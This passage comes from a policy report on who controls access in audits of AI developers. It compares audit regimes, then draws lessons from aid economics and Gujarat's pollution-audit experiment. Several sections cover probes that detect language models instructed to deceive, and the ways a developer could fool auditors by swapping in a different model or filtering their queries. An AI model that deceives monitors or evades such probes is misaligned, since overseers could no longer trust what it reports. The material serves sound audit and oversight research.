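| Illinois audit | Developer | Developer | The law, together with the developer's own framework | Developer, under a legal duty | Developer, within limits on redaction |
| FRONTIER Act verification (proposed) | Developer, from licensed organisations | Unstated, presumably the developer | Verifier, under federal rules | Developer, under a legal duty | Developer, but officials can review redactions |
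| UK and US government institutes | Government | Government | Agreement between the two | Developer, by consent | Depends on the agreement |
| Public products and open-weight models | Auditor | Auditor or its donors | Auditor | Already open | Auditor |

The Commission's approach is the only one in which the developer can neither choose the auditor nor refuse access. It works case by case and confidentially, while the American laws and bills would produce regular public reports from an auditor the developer chose.

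### Testing without permission

Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine its internals, and anyone with an account can test a public product. This kind of testing leaves all five powers with the auditor. But it happens after release, when a dangerous model may already have done harm, and it can't cover internal models or company records.

Auditors who test a public product also depend on the developer, because it can suspend their accounts. An auditor looking for dangerous behaviour sends the same kinds of messages as a criminal would, and people have used ordinary access to copy a model's abilities or extract its training data. A developer that suspends an auditor's account may therefore be enforcing sensible rules, but the auditor still loses access and may worry about being sued for breaking the terms of use.

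In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" in which developers would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and follow agreed rules on disclosure. The hard part is deciding who is acting in good faith. If the developer decides, it can withdraw the protection from a researcher whose findings it dislikes. An independent institution could vet researchers instead, much as EU regulators vet those who want data from large online platforms.

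Signatories of the EU Code similarly promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators of their released models, as long as the evaluators don't disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public. That helps evaluators whom the developer has accepted, but researchers without any developer's acceptance would need legal protection.

### The case for leaving access to the developer

A developer could accept that it has a conflict of interest and still argue that it should control access because it runs the systems. It could say that deep access can expose model weights, trade secrets or customers' data, that outsiders don't know the systems well enough to use such access safely or understand what they find, and that tests on live systems can hurt people who never agreed to take part.

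The danger of leaks is real. Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, after three workshops and discussions with 39 experts. They list seven security risks that come with outside evaluation:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its abilities from what the evaluator sees;
- tampering with the model;
- bypassing of its safeguards;
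- accidental exposure of sensitive material;
- stolen passwords or access keys;
- access that continues after the evaluation should have ended.

They then rate how severe each risk is for six types of access, from simple queries to the computing infrastructure. Google supported the project. The ratings are expert judgements, not counts of actual breaches. They can help a developer decide what to protect, but a regulator can't use them to estimate how often an auditor will cause a serious leak. The earlier worked example's figure of one extra leak per hundred audits is still a guess.

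Theft of the weights is the worst case because a developer can't recall a copied model, whereas it can cancel a stolen key, such as the one that attackers took from METR. This risk is a good reason to keep weights off an auditor's laptop, but not to let the developer choose an auditor that it expects to be lenient, because thieves can steal weights from a lenient auditor too.

Under the Illinois text, the developer can't refuse an auditor the necessary materials, but it can require the auditor to read them on site and restrict note-taking and copying. These rules can still make an audit ineffective, because an auditor who has to compare thousands of pages from memory won't find much. The federal bill's verification section requires that security rules be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting secrets. The Illinois Senate text contains no such limit.

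Some security measures also conflict with independence. The European Commission can make a developer stop logging what the Commission's evaluators do, as far as the evaluation requires. Otherwise the developer could see their questions and work out what they suspected. But companies also use these logs to detect when someone has stolen an evaluator's password. As a compromise, a third party could keep the logs and open them only after a suspected breach.

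### Secure rooms, remote analysis and limited access

Engineers can reduce the risk of leaks in several ways, but all of them need the developer's help. For a secure room, the developer must provide the space and equipment and load the right records. An auditor who finds a gap in the records, as the Hugging Face investigators did, must ask the developer for the rest.

Remote analysis, in which the auditor's program runs on the developer's computers, protects the weights well. But the developer has to keep the interface working and check that programs won't smuggle data out before approving them. The developer can also read the auditor's program, which may reveal what the auditor is looking for.

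A third approach is to give each auditor only the access its question requires. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot treats two groups differently, for example, doesn't need to see the training code. Limiting access this way would expose fewer secrets, but somebody has to decide what each question requires. If the developer decides, it gains another way to control the audit's scope.

The developer is also right that outsiders lack context and misread unfamiliar systems, but part of their ignorance comes from the terms they work under. In the Hugging Face investigation, the three researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Longer visits would help, as would requiring staff to explain the systems. The federal bill would give auditors access to personnel, but that would not guarantee that engineers are helpful.

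The July breach is good evidence that live tests can go badly wrong, but it is weaker evidence for developer control, because OpenAI was running the test. An auditor can do most of the dangerous experiments on an isolated copy of the model, if the developer supplies the copy and enough computing power to run it. The copy may lack the real product's filters, tools and monitoring, so results may not carry over. Some tests, such as an attack on a company's monitoring, have to touch the real system. Allowing the developer to postpone those tests for a stated safety reason, but not to cancel them, would protect the public.

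### How much access does an audit need?

Most arguments about auditors' powers assume that more access is better. In November, Goyal, Cen and Ho tested that assumption in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) by varying three resources at once. "Access" meant how far into the model the auditor could see, from its final answer through its internal layers. "Data" meant the number of queries or transcripts, and "compute" meant the size of the auditor's own analysis tool, not the cost of running the model.

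The tool, called a probe, is a small neural network that learns to answer the audit question from labelled examples. The researchers trained a probe for each combination of resources and tested it on examples it had not seen. They repeated each combination 64 times because chance affects how well a probe learns. They then looked for combinations that did equally well, to see whether an auditor could make up for less access with more queries, or the reverse.

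In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers built 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes and allowed between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor can measure the gap by collecting enough of the model's answers.

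Lie detection gave a different result. The researchers used four open-weight language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model to answer honestly or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

They scored each probe by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the average scores they reported for three combinations.

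| What the auditor could see | Transcripts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Replies and word probabilities, no internal layers | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one internal layer | 100 | 0.92 |
| The same, plus one internal layer | 3,000 | 0.98 |

Access to one layer therefore helped slightly more than having 30 times as many transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. A developer that agreed to open only the layer nearest the output would have given the auditor almost all the benefit of full access to the internals on this task.

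But the probes did much worse on new kinds of lies. With all the layers and all the transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model lied by choosing a different answer under pressure from the one it gave in neutral conditions, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More transcripts often made this worse, and for some models so did more access. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. An auditor checking whether a frontier model deceives anyone is looking for lies that nobody has labelled yet, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to how well probes would work in an audit.

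The study supports asking for more queries in some audits when a developer won't open its model's internals. An auditor checking for discrimination loses very little by doing so. In terms of the earlier worked example, the extra queries raise an independent auditor's chance of finding a fault and add less to the risk of a leak than access to the internals would. This also weakens the developer's claim to be indispensable, at least for questions about a model's outward behaviour.

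The exchange rate is only a rough estimate. Many of the charts show the best of the 64 attempts, and a real auditor wouldn't know which of its attempts was best, but a better method might also achieve more with the same resources. The value of access also varied between models. With only the text of the replies, the probes scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's, so a rule that suits one model may be wrong for another.

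To find out how much access is enough for a new closed model, someone first has to study it with full access and known answers. If the developer did this, it would be deciding how much access its own auditors need. A trusted outside team could instead do the study once and publish only the result.

### When the developer runs the computers

Even if the Commission orders access to a model, the experts could end up testing the wrong system. The developer could connect them to a slightly different, better-behaved model, or pass their questions through a filter that ordinary users don't get.

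Goyal and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem. They trained 1,500 small models and simulated a developer who sometimes cheated by returning the model's response to a different question. To make the swap hard to spot, they chose a substitute question that was as similar as possible to the original and that the model answered with similar confidence but the opposite answer.

An auditor who saw only the final answers could do no better than guess, regardless of the number of queries or the size of its probe. Seeing the model's raw score for each answer raised the average result from 0.50 to 0.58. Adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, for a total of about 0.69. The gain from the layer nearest the input probably came from traces of the original question that fade in later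 layers. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

So deeper access helps an auditor catch a dishonest developer as well as a faulty model. But 0.69 is far from reliable, and these were tiny models with five inputs each. The imaginary developer also handed over the genuine internal record of the substituted answer. A real developer could try to forge the record, though Goyal and colleagues expect this to be difficult across many layers. It could also run a different model from start to finish, which would leave no such mismatch.

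A developer can also give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so the auditor can check later whether the file is still the same. The fingerprint doesn't prove that customers get that model. To test this, the auditor could repeatedly send the same questions to the audited model and, from an ordinary account, to the public product, then compare the answers. Neither method helps much with a model that the developer uses only internally and hasn't told anyone about. An employee who knows about it might tell the auditor, which is another reason the rules on talking to staff matter.

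The auditor could avoid using the developer's computers by running a copy of the model on its own computers or a government's. The Commission's rules allow it to ask for the weights. But a second copy would give thieves another place to steal the weights from, and the auditor would need a great deal of computing power and probably the developer's engineers to make the copy work. The added risk is hard to justify for an ordinary audit, but it might be worth taking if a regulator had good reason to suspect that a developer was faking its demonstrations.

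Short of that, people independent of the developer can choose and pay the auditor, decide what it asks for and publish the answer, but the auditor still relies on the developer to show it the real system. A legal order doesn't remove that reliance, but it adds to the penalties for abusing it. A developer that misleads a voluntary partner risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. If it breaks the AI Act, it also risks a fine, and the Commission can keep the model off the European market while it investigates if it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious harm.

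## What does foreign aid show about working through an intermediary or around it?

Governments that give foreign aid have long had to choose between working through an intermediary they don't fully trust and going around it. A donor that wants to pay for healthcare in a badly governed country can give the money to the health ministry, which may waste or steal some of it, or hire a charity to run separate clinics. Economists have measured the results of both approaches, sometimes in randomised trials, so the evidence is much better than the evidence on AI audits.

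Taxpayers in a rich country fund an aid agency, which pays a government or charity in a poorer country to help people such as the residents of a village. When a town repairs its own roads badly, the people who drive on them can vote out the mayor. When foreign aid pays for the repairs, the villagers who use the road can't vote in the donor country's elections, and the voters there never see the road. Bertin Martens and three other economists called this a broken feedback loop in *The Institutional Economics of Foreign Aid* (2002). Managers at an aid agency may then judge their staff by what they can see from headquarters, such as how much money the staff spent.

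AI audits have a similar break. The public can stop buying a product or press a government to act, but it can't see a developer's internal records. Employees can see many of those records, but they usually can't publish them. An auditor can connect the two groups only if it receives the evidence.

### How much of a school grant reached the schools

In the early 1990s Uganda's central government gave primary schools a yearly grant for textbooks, chalk and similar costs. This was the government's own money, not foreign aid, but it went through an intermediary, the district offices. To find out how much reached the schools, *Local Capture* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2004) compared the amounts the central government released between 1991 and 1995 with the records of 250 schools.

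On average, the schools received 13% of the grant, and most received nothing. The share had risen only to 22% by 1995. World Bank staff had audited the releases from the central government, and nearly all the money had reached the districts. It disappeared in the district offices, which the audit did not cover. Interviews and other anecdotal evidence suggested that local politicians had spent much of it on keeping their supporters happy.

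District officials could keep the grant because most teachers and parents didn't know that their school was entitled to one. Withholding teachers' pay would have caused more of an outcry, since every teacher knew her salary. Teachers who ran out of chalk might not know that their school was owed any, just as an auditor may not know that a record exists.

Reinikka and Svensson attribute the differences between schools to bargaining. A school that suspects a shortfall can spend time and money investigating and complaining. The official hands over just enough that complaining isn't worth the trouble.

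Suppose a school is owed 100, and a complaint would cost it 20 and succeed half the time. If the school has received s, complaining would gain it 0.5 × (100 − s) on average, which is more than 20 when s is below 60. The official therefore hands over 60. If a complaint cost the school 50 or more, he could hand over nothing. The survey data fit this explanation, because schools in better-off communities, which could more easily afford a complaint, received a larger share of their grants. An auditor that complains also risks not being invited back by the developer, so a developer can hand over less to an auditor that depends on it.

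Money for schools also went missing outside Uganda, which had recently come out of a civil war. Similar surveys found that 57% of the money for school supplies and running costs went missing in Tanzania and 49% in Ghana, although the Ghanaian figure relied on people's memories. Zambia had two kinds of school grant. Most of the money arrived from the grant that gave every school a fixed amount, but only about a quarter arrived from the one that district officials decided how to distribute. School officials understood the fixed grant well, so they would have known if it was missing.

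### What happened after newspapers published the figures

When the Ugandan government learned how much money was missing, it began publishing in newspapers how much it transferred to each district every month. By 2001 schools were receiving 80% of their grants on average, up from about 20% in the mid-1990s, according to a summary by The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work on communication and development.

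The government had changed other policies too, so the whole rise can't be attributed to the newspapers. Reinikka and Svensson's *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* tries to isolate the newspapers' effect by comparing schools at different distances from the nearest newspaper outlet. The improvement was larger at schools closer to an outlet. 3ie, an organisation that promotes the evaluation of development programmes, explains that enrolment and learning also improved where officials took less of the grant. Schools near an outlet may differ from remote ones in other ways, for example because officials visit them more often, so comparing them provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial would.

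The campaign could also rely on a finance ministry that knew exactly how much it had released and wanted the public to know, an advantage an auditor usually lacks. An AI auditor can report what a developer refused to provide, but it can't give a full account of what it should have received.

### Auditing village roads

Publicity relies on citizens to pressure the intermediary, but a government can also send in auditors. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a randomised trial in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. In each village, an elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and reported the costs. The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4% of these projects. In randomly selected areas, every village team in the study learned before building started that its project was certain to be audited.

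He used his own staff, rather than the auditors, to check whether this worked. His engineers arrived unannounced and dug ten small holes in each road to measure how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and his survey team asked about local prices and wages. He then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. A second, independent measurement like this, called a backcheck, can also test whether auditors report truthfully. In this trial the auditors' scores for record-keeping matched the engineers' findings reasonably well, so at least some of the auditors were doing their job.

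About 28% of the reported spending on roads was missing in villages without a guaranteed audit, compared with 19% in villages with one. Olken puts the effect at about eight percentage points, though his estimates range from roughly five to nine depending on the method, and some are not statistically significant by the usual standard. Most of the reduction seems to have come from the threat of an audit, since audits during construction had no measurable effect beyond that of the audits after the road was finished.

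The auditors rarely caught anyone stealing. They reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt. This may explain why almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Punishment by voters also mattered. Auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, and Olken estimated that an audit would cut missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years.

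When an audit was certain, village officials gave more jobs on the project to their relatives, and the auditors did not check who was working. Some of the relatives may have been good workers, but the increase is consistent with officials replacing one way of benefiting from the project with another.

Olken also asked villagers to monitor the project, in some villages by distributing anonymous comment forms. The forms reduced missing spending only when schoolchildren took them home. When neighbourhood leaders handed out the same anonymous forms, village elites could direct them to their supporters and leave other villagers without one.

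The trial shows that auditors can change an intermediary's behaviour even when their reports contain little proof of wrongdoing, provided the intermediary can't refuse the audit. It couldn't test whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditors, because they all came from one government agency. A later experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did test that.

### When donors go around a government

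A donor can avoid the problem of a dishonest ministry by not giving it any money, which is called bypass. Dietrich (2013), in *Bypass or Engage?*, counts aid as bypass when donors send it through charities, international organisations such as UNICEF, private contractors or other bodies outside the recipient government. In 2008, more than 60% of the aid that donor governments gave to Haiti bypassed its government, compared with 15% in Tanzania, which was better governed.

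Dietrich studied the aid that 22 donor countries gave from 2005 to 2009 to see whether this was a general pattern. She measured the quality of a recipient's government on a scale from 0 to 5 and allowed for other influences, such as civil war, trade and former colonial ties. For countries that scored around 1, such as Chad and Sudan, her model predicts that donors would send more than 90% of their aid around the government. The prediction falls to about 45% for an average country and to less than 20% for one that scores 3.5, such as Chile.

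Donors therefore seem to trust an intermediary more when it has earned that trust, which is sensible. But Dietrich didn't test whether bypass leaves poor people better off. She calls it a "double-edged sword" because it may bring relief quickly but delay a country's ability to run its own services.

Donors also differed for reasons that had little to do with the recipients. In 2009, nearly 70% of Finland's aid bypassed recipient governments, compared with less than 10% of France's and Greece's. In later work on 23 donor countries, summarised by the blog Devpolicy (2016), Dietrich found that countries that favour markets at home, such as the United States and Britain, were more likely to bypass badly run governments abroad. According to the summary of her book in Brookings' *Does foreign aid engage or bypass partner governments?*, officials try to minimise risk, but their agency's rules affect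 how they respond to it.

Donors can also change routes quickly. By February 2026 the United States had in effect closed its aid agency, USAID, and was bypassing charities to give money directly to governments, according to PDRI-DevLab (2026), a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Such a large change probably reflected a new administration's politics more than new evidence about which route works better.

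Regulators of AI may also act out of habit. American legislators are used to companies that hire their own financial auditors, and the Illinois law copies that arrangement. The European Commission, which is used to running its own investigations, can choose its own experts. Each approach may be right for its purpose, but a regulator's preference for one is weak evidence that it works better.

### What a charity can take from the service it bypasses

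Working around an intermediary can also damage it. Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda*, studied what happened when a large international charity began to offer basic healthcare in rural Uganda. The charity entered 66 randomly chosen villages out of 127. Just over half of the 127 already had a government health worker, an unpaid volunteer who visited families with young children. The charity's workers made similar visits but also earned money by selling household products such as soap.

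In villages that had no government health worker, the share of households that received care from any health worker rose by 31 percentage points. In villages that already had one, the share fell by 14 points, from about 59% to 45%. In about half of the villages that already had one, the charity had hired the government's volunteer health worker, so the village gained no extra health worker.

Infant deaths followed the same pattern. They fell sharply in villages that previously had no health worker, fell where the charity hired a second person, and rose where it hired the government's volunteer. The last two groups were not assigned at random, and the charity may have hired the volunteer in villages that differed in other ways, such as having fewer capable people. *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2025), the published version of the study,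 also concludes that the charity added to government healthcare where skilled workers were relatively plentiful and replaced some of it where they were scarce.

Care got worse even though the same person was doing a similar job for money. One likely reason is that the charity paid for sales and not for health visits. In a separate survey, its workers spent only 21% to 37% of their time on free healthcare. An auditor that also sells software or advice to developers could likewise shift its effort from audits to sales, even if nobody asks it to be lenient.

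The charity also had an unintended effect on schools. In villages with no government health worker, its arrival made the local school about five percentage points less likely to have opened at all in the previous week. Deserranno and her colleagues suspect that the charity had hired teachers part-time, though they had no data on the teachers.

AI evaluation is also short of skilled people. If a new independent body hired METR's researchers, the total amount of checking might not increase. If it hired from a developer's safety team, fewer people inside the company would be looking for faults before release. A new body would add the most if it checked companies that do little checking of their own, or if it trained new people instead of competing for existing ones. The shortage is a reason for an independent body to recruit carefully, but it doesn't justify leaving control of access to the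 developer.

### How much freedom should people in the field have?

Whichever route a donor chooses, someone must decide how closely headquarters should control the people doing the work. Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) examines this question using data on more than 14,000 projects from nine aid agencies and pairs of detailed case studies. Honig argues that tight control does the most harm when conditions are unpredictable and results are hard to measure. His data rely heavily on the agencies' own project ratings, which may be generous, but the case studies support the same conclusion.

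A road is easy to measure, so headquarters can set a target for how many kilometres to build. It is much harder to measure whether a ministry is making better decisions. If headquarters sets a target for the number of officials trained, staff can meet it without improving anything and will have less time for unforeseen problems.

In an AI audit, testing a model against a fixed set of questions is more like building a road, while investigating how a company handled an incident is more like reforming a ministry. The Hugging Face investigation had seven questions fixed in advance, which would have suited a routine test better than an inquiry into something nobody had seen before.

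An auditor with more freedom could use it to avoid awkward subjects, which is the usual risk in delegating a decision. Honig's argument therefore supports letting a trustworthy auditor, rather than the developer, decide which leads to follow.

### Two routes into Syria

During Syria's civil war, the United Nations delivered aid both through the government and around it. Its agencies in Damascus worked with the consent of Bashar al-Assad's government, which issued visas, approved local partners and decided which convoys could travel. In July 2014, Security Council Resolution 2165 also allowed the UN to send trucks in from neighbouring countries without that consent, as long as it notified Damascus. The trucks could use two border crossings from Turkey and one each from Jordan and Iraq, and UN monitors checked their loads before they crossed.

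Working through the Syrian government let the UN reach the large population in government-held territory, which trucks from Turkey could not have done. But the government took a share of the money by making UN agencies exchange dollars at an official rate well below the market rate. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and their partners estimated in 2021 that Syria's central bank had kept about half of each aid dollar exchanged this way in 2020.

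The government also controlled what the convoys carried. In March 2018 a World Health Organization official said that Syrian security officers had removed about 70% of the medical supplies from a convoy to Eastern Ghouta, a besieged area near Damascus. They had taken out insulin and surgical supplies.

The need for consent also seems to have influenced what the UN wrote. In January 2016, Foreign Policy magazine reported that UN officials had revised their relief plan for Syria after consulting the government, removing references to besieged areas. Later that year, more than 70 aid groups stopped sharing information with the UN because they believed the government had too much influence over relief. UN officials could argue that careful wording kept food moving to millions of people. METR made a similar but milder compromise when it left some unflattering claims out of its report on four developers.

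The cross-border route reached more than two million people a month in the north-west, but it depended on Turkey's cooperation and on the Security Council, where Russia, Assad's ally, had a veto. By July 2020 the Council had reduced the four crossings to one. In July 2023 Russia vetoed a renewal and the Council's authorization lapsed. The UN then kept using the crossing with permission from Damascus.

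Bypassing the Syrian government didn't prevent theft either. USAID's inspector general reported in 2018 that employees of one charity had diverted thousands of food kits in north-western Syria, some of them to fighters.

Relying on a single crossing also slowed emergency relief. After the February 2023 earthquake, the first UN convoy took three days to reach the north-west, and a week passed before Assad agreed to let the UN use two more crossings.

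Security Council Resolution 2165 also allowed UN convoys to cross front lines inside Syria without the government's consent. But they still had to pass government checkpoints, and the convoy to Eastern Ghouta lost its medicine almost four years after the Council's vote. Legal authority let the UN do without the government's cooperation only where Assad's forces didn't control the road.

### Who needs whom?

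An aid donor usually has something the recipient government wants. If a ministry steals the money, the donor can hold back the next payment or give it to a charity instead. In an AI audit, the developer has the bargaining power, because it holds the evidence the auditor wants and can end the relationship with little immediate loss.

Relief in Syria is a closer match to auditing than ordinary aid to a government's budget is. The UN had the food and medicine, but the Syrian government controlled access to many of the people who needed them. Carrying out a threat to stop deliveries would have hurt civilians more than the government. An auditor that withdraws has a similar problem, because the public may then know even less about the developer.

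The table compares the three situations.

| | Ugandan school grant | UN relief in Syria | Audit of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to get through | Money | Food, medicine and staff | Evidence |
| Who holds it at the start | Central government | The UN and its donors | The developer |
| Who can block it | District officials | Damascus, where its forces controlled the roads | The developer |
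| Ways around | Pay the schools directly | Cross from a neighbouring country | Test public products and open-weight models |
| What the outside party can threaten | To stop or redirect the money | To stop relief, mainly at civilians' expense | To withhold its approval or criticise the developer publicly |

The comparison with Syria is imperfect because Assad had lost control of part of the country, so the UN could deliver aid there without his consent. A developer normally controls all of its internal records. There may be a few partial exceptions. For example, cloud companies that rent computers to a developer know something about how much computing it uses, which might help reveal a large training run it hadn't disclosed.

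### Which lessons carry over to AI audits?

Going around an intermediary they don't trust is the lesson donors follow most often, and it is the one that most clearly fails for AI audits. A donor can give Haiti's share of the money to a charity because the money belongs to the donor, but an auditor can't get a developer's training records from anyone else.

Threatening to withhold approval works poorly for the same reason. If an auditor refuses to approve, the developer may find a more agreeable one. The threat is stronger if the developer needs a particular auditor's approval, or if all the respected auditors insist on the same minimum terms.

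A regulator is in a better position, because it controls something the developer wants. The European Commission can keep a model off the European market in some circumstances, much as a donor can hold back a payment. But according to a long line of research that Dietrich cites, donors often can't credibly enforce the conditions they attach to aid. A regulator might also hesitate to block a model that many businesses in its own country rely on.

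The lessons about information apply better to AI audits, because they don't depend on who has the stronger bargaining position. Zambia's fixed grants reached schools that knew what they were owed. Similarly, a public list of the records every auditor should receive would let auditors see when something was missing and let readers compare developers. The list would never be complete, because companies keep different records and create new kinds. But it would make complaining easier, as the newspapers did in Uganda, because an auditor could point to a standard instead of defending its own request.

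Olken's comment forms suggest giving employees a way to reach the auditor without going through their managers. OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may talk to, which is similar to having the village head hand out the forms. Even with a separate channel, the auditor would still have to check what employees said.

Officials are also likely to move their misconduct to areas auditors don't check, as the extra jobs for relatives suggest. An audit that covers only released models gives a developer a reason to take more risks with models it uses internally. Auditors can't examine everything, but they can vary what they examine and avoid announcing it too far in advance.

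The main result of Olken's trial applies only partly to AI audits. His audits deterred theft because the village teams knew that government auditors would come whether or not they were welcome. An AI developer has much less to fear if it can postpone an audit, narrow it or withdraw without public notice. A legal duty such as the one in Illinois would make AI audits more like Olken's in Indonesia.

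The backcheck is even harder to copy. Olken's engineers could measure a finished road themselves because it lay in the open and they needed little more than permission to dig. But some villages that had covered their roads with asphalt refused that permission, and Olken had to leave those roads out of his results. An AI developer can also refuse, and everything an auditor would want to inspect is on the developer's property.

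## What happens when the inspected party chooses and pays its inspector?

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat report differently when the audited party hires them, a question Olken's trial in Indonesia did not test. In their experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), they let half of a group of factories keep hiring their own pollution auditors and took that choice away from the other half. They also measured the pollution independently, so they could tell which auditors were reporting truthfully.

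### How factories bought a clean report

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each factory hired a private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons and sampled the wastewater and chimney gases. The firm then sent its report to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

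Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules for auditors looked strict. Each audit team needed four people with relevant degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The Board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report.

Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000. According to auditors and factories, some reports sold for as little as 10,000. At these prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information, and the Board reviewed the reports mostly as a formality.

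To find out how unreliable the auditors' measurements were, the researchers paid engineering colleges to do backchecks, repeating the measurements at the same places soon afterwards. The table shows the results for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, at factories that hired their own auditors.

| Particulate reading | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
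| Just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| Well within it | 20% | 22% |

Auditors seem to have preferred to report figures that passed without looking suspiciously good. They may have done so even for some quite clean factories, because inventing a figure costs less than measuring one. Those factories would then have got no credit for being clean.

Across all pollutants, 56% of the backchecks were within the legal limits, but auditors reported compliance for nearly 85%. At least a third of the auditors' compliant readings were therefore false.

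### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, during 2009 and 2010. For a randomly selected half of them, the researchers and the Board changed the system in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year. This was enough to cover a proper audit and leave a modest profit.
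- The engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 8% of the readings that auditors called compliant were false, down from at least 34%. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39% of particulate readings just within the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

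Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than at a factory that had hired it directly, so the result can't be explained by better auditors being keener to join the new scheme. People who use AI audits often judge them by the auditor's name, but in Gujarat the terms of the particular audit were a better guide, because the same firm could be much more honest under one system than the other.

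### Why cleaner reports led to only some cleaner factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings are spread). Most of the drop came from water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

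A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were real, because those factories had a history of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest factories had cleaned up, but mostly not enough to comply. This fits how the Board punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases. For pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Accurate reports reduced pollution mainly where the Board was likely to punish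 it, so an accurate AI audit would probably change little if nobody acted on it.

About 30% of factories in each group also submitted no audit report in a typical year, even though the penalty could be closure. Some had closed or claimed to be exempt, but others took the risk. The researchers suspect that especially dirty factories were more likely to avoid reporting under the old system. Anyone who studied only the submitted reports would have missed the factories that didn't report.

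### Why no single change gets the credit

The researchers introduced the changes together, and they didn't have enough factories to test each one separately. They also doubted that some would work alone. With only a higher fee, an auditor could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the factory. With only random assignment, the usual fee would still have been too low to pay for the measurements. With only backchecks, auditors known to be lenient would still have attracted more customers.

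Auditors under the new system had been reporting less pollution over the first year, but the pollution they reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Nothing similar happened at the other factories. This suggests that paying for accuracy made auditors more truthful, but the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else that changed at the start of the second year might explain the jump.

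Tentative evidence also suggests that backchecks mattered in their own right. Late in the experiment, the colleges began to backcheck some factories that still chose and paid their own auditors. Auditors who had recently been backchecked in this way then reported more accurately at other such factories. Both pieces of evidence concern the checking of auditors, so they don't show how much taking selection and payment away from the factories achieved without backchecks.

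Duflo and her colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They warn that the results might weaken over time if the backcheckers began to collude with the auditors. The same concern arises in Kofman and Lawarrée's model of two supervisors.

### Gujarat's permanent system and India's national rules

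Gujarat adopted part of the package in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the factory nor an official can pick them, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, a research network that several of the economists belong to. The new guidelines also require checks on auditors' work, as J-PAL announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

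But the factories still pay for their audits, at a fixed fee. This is a sensible compromise if the state has little money, because a factory that can't choose its auditor or bargain over the fee has less to offer in return for a lenient report, though it could still offer a bribe. The experiment didn't test this combination, because its auditors were paid from a pool of money that the researchers had raised.

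India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also call for random assignment. But the rules list audits commissioned by a project's owner among an auditor's possible jobs, without explaining how this fits with random assignment. They leave audit fees to later guidelines.

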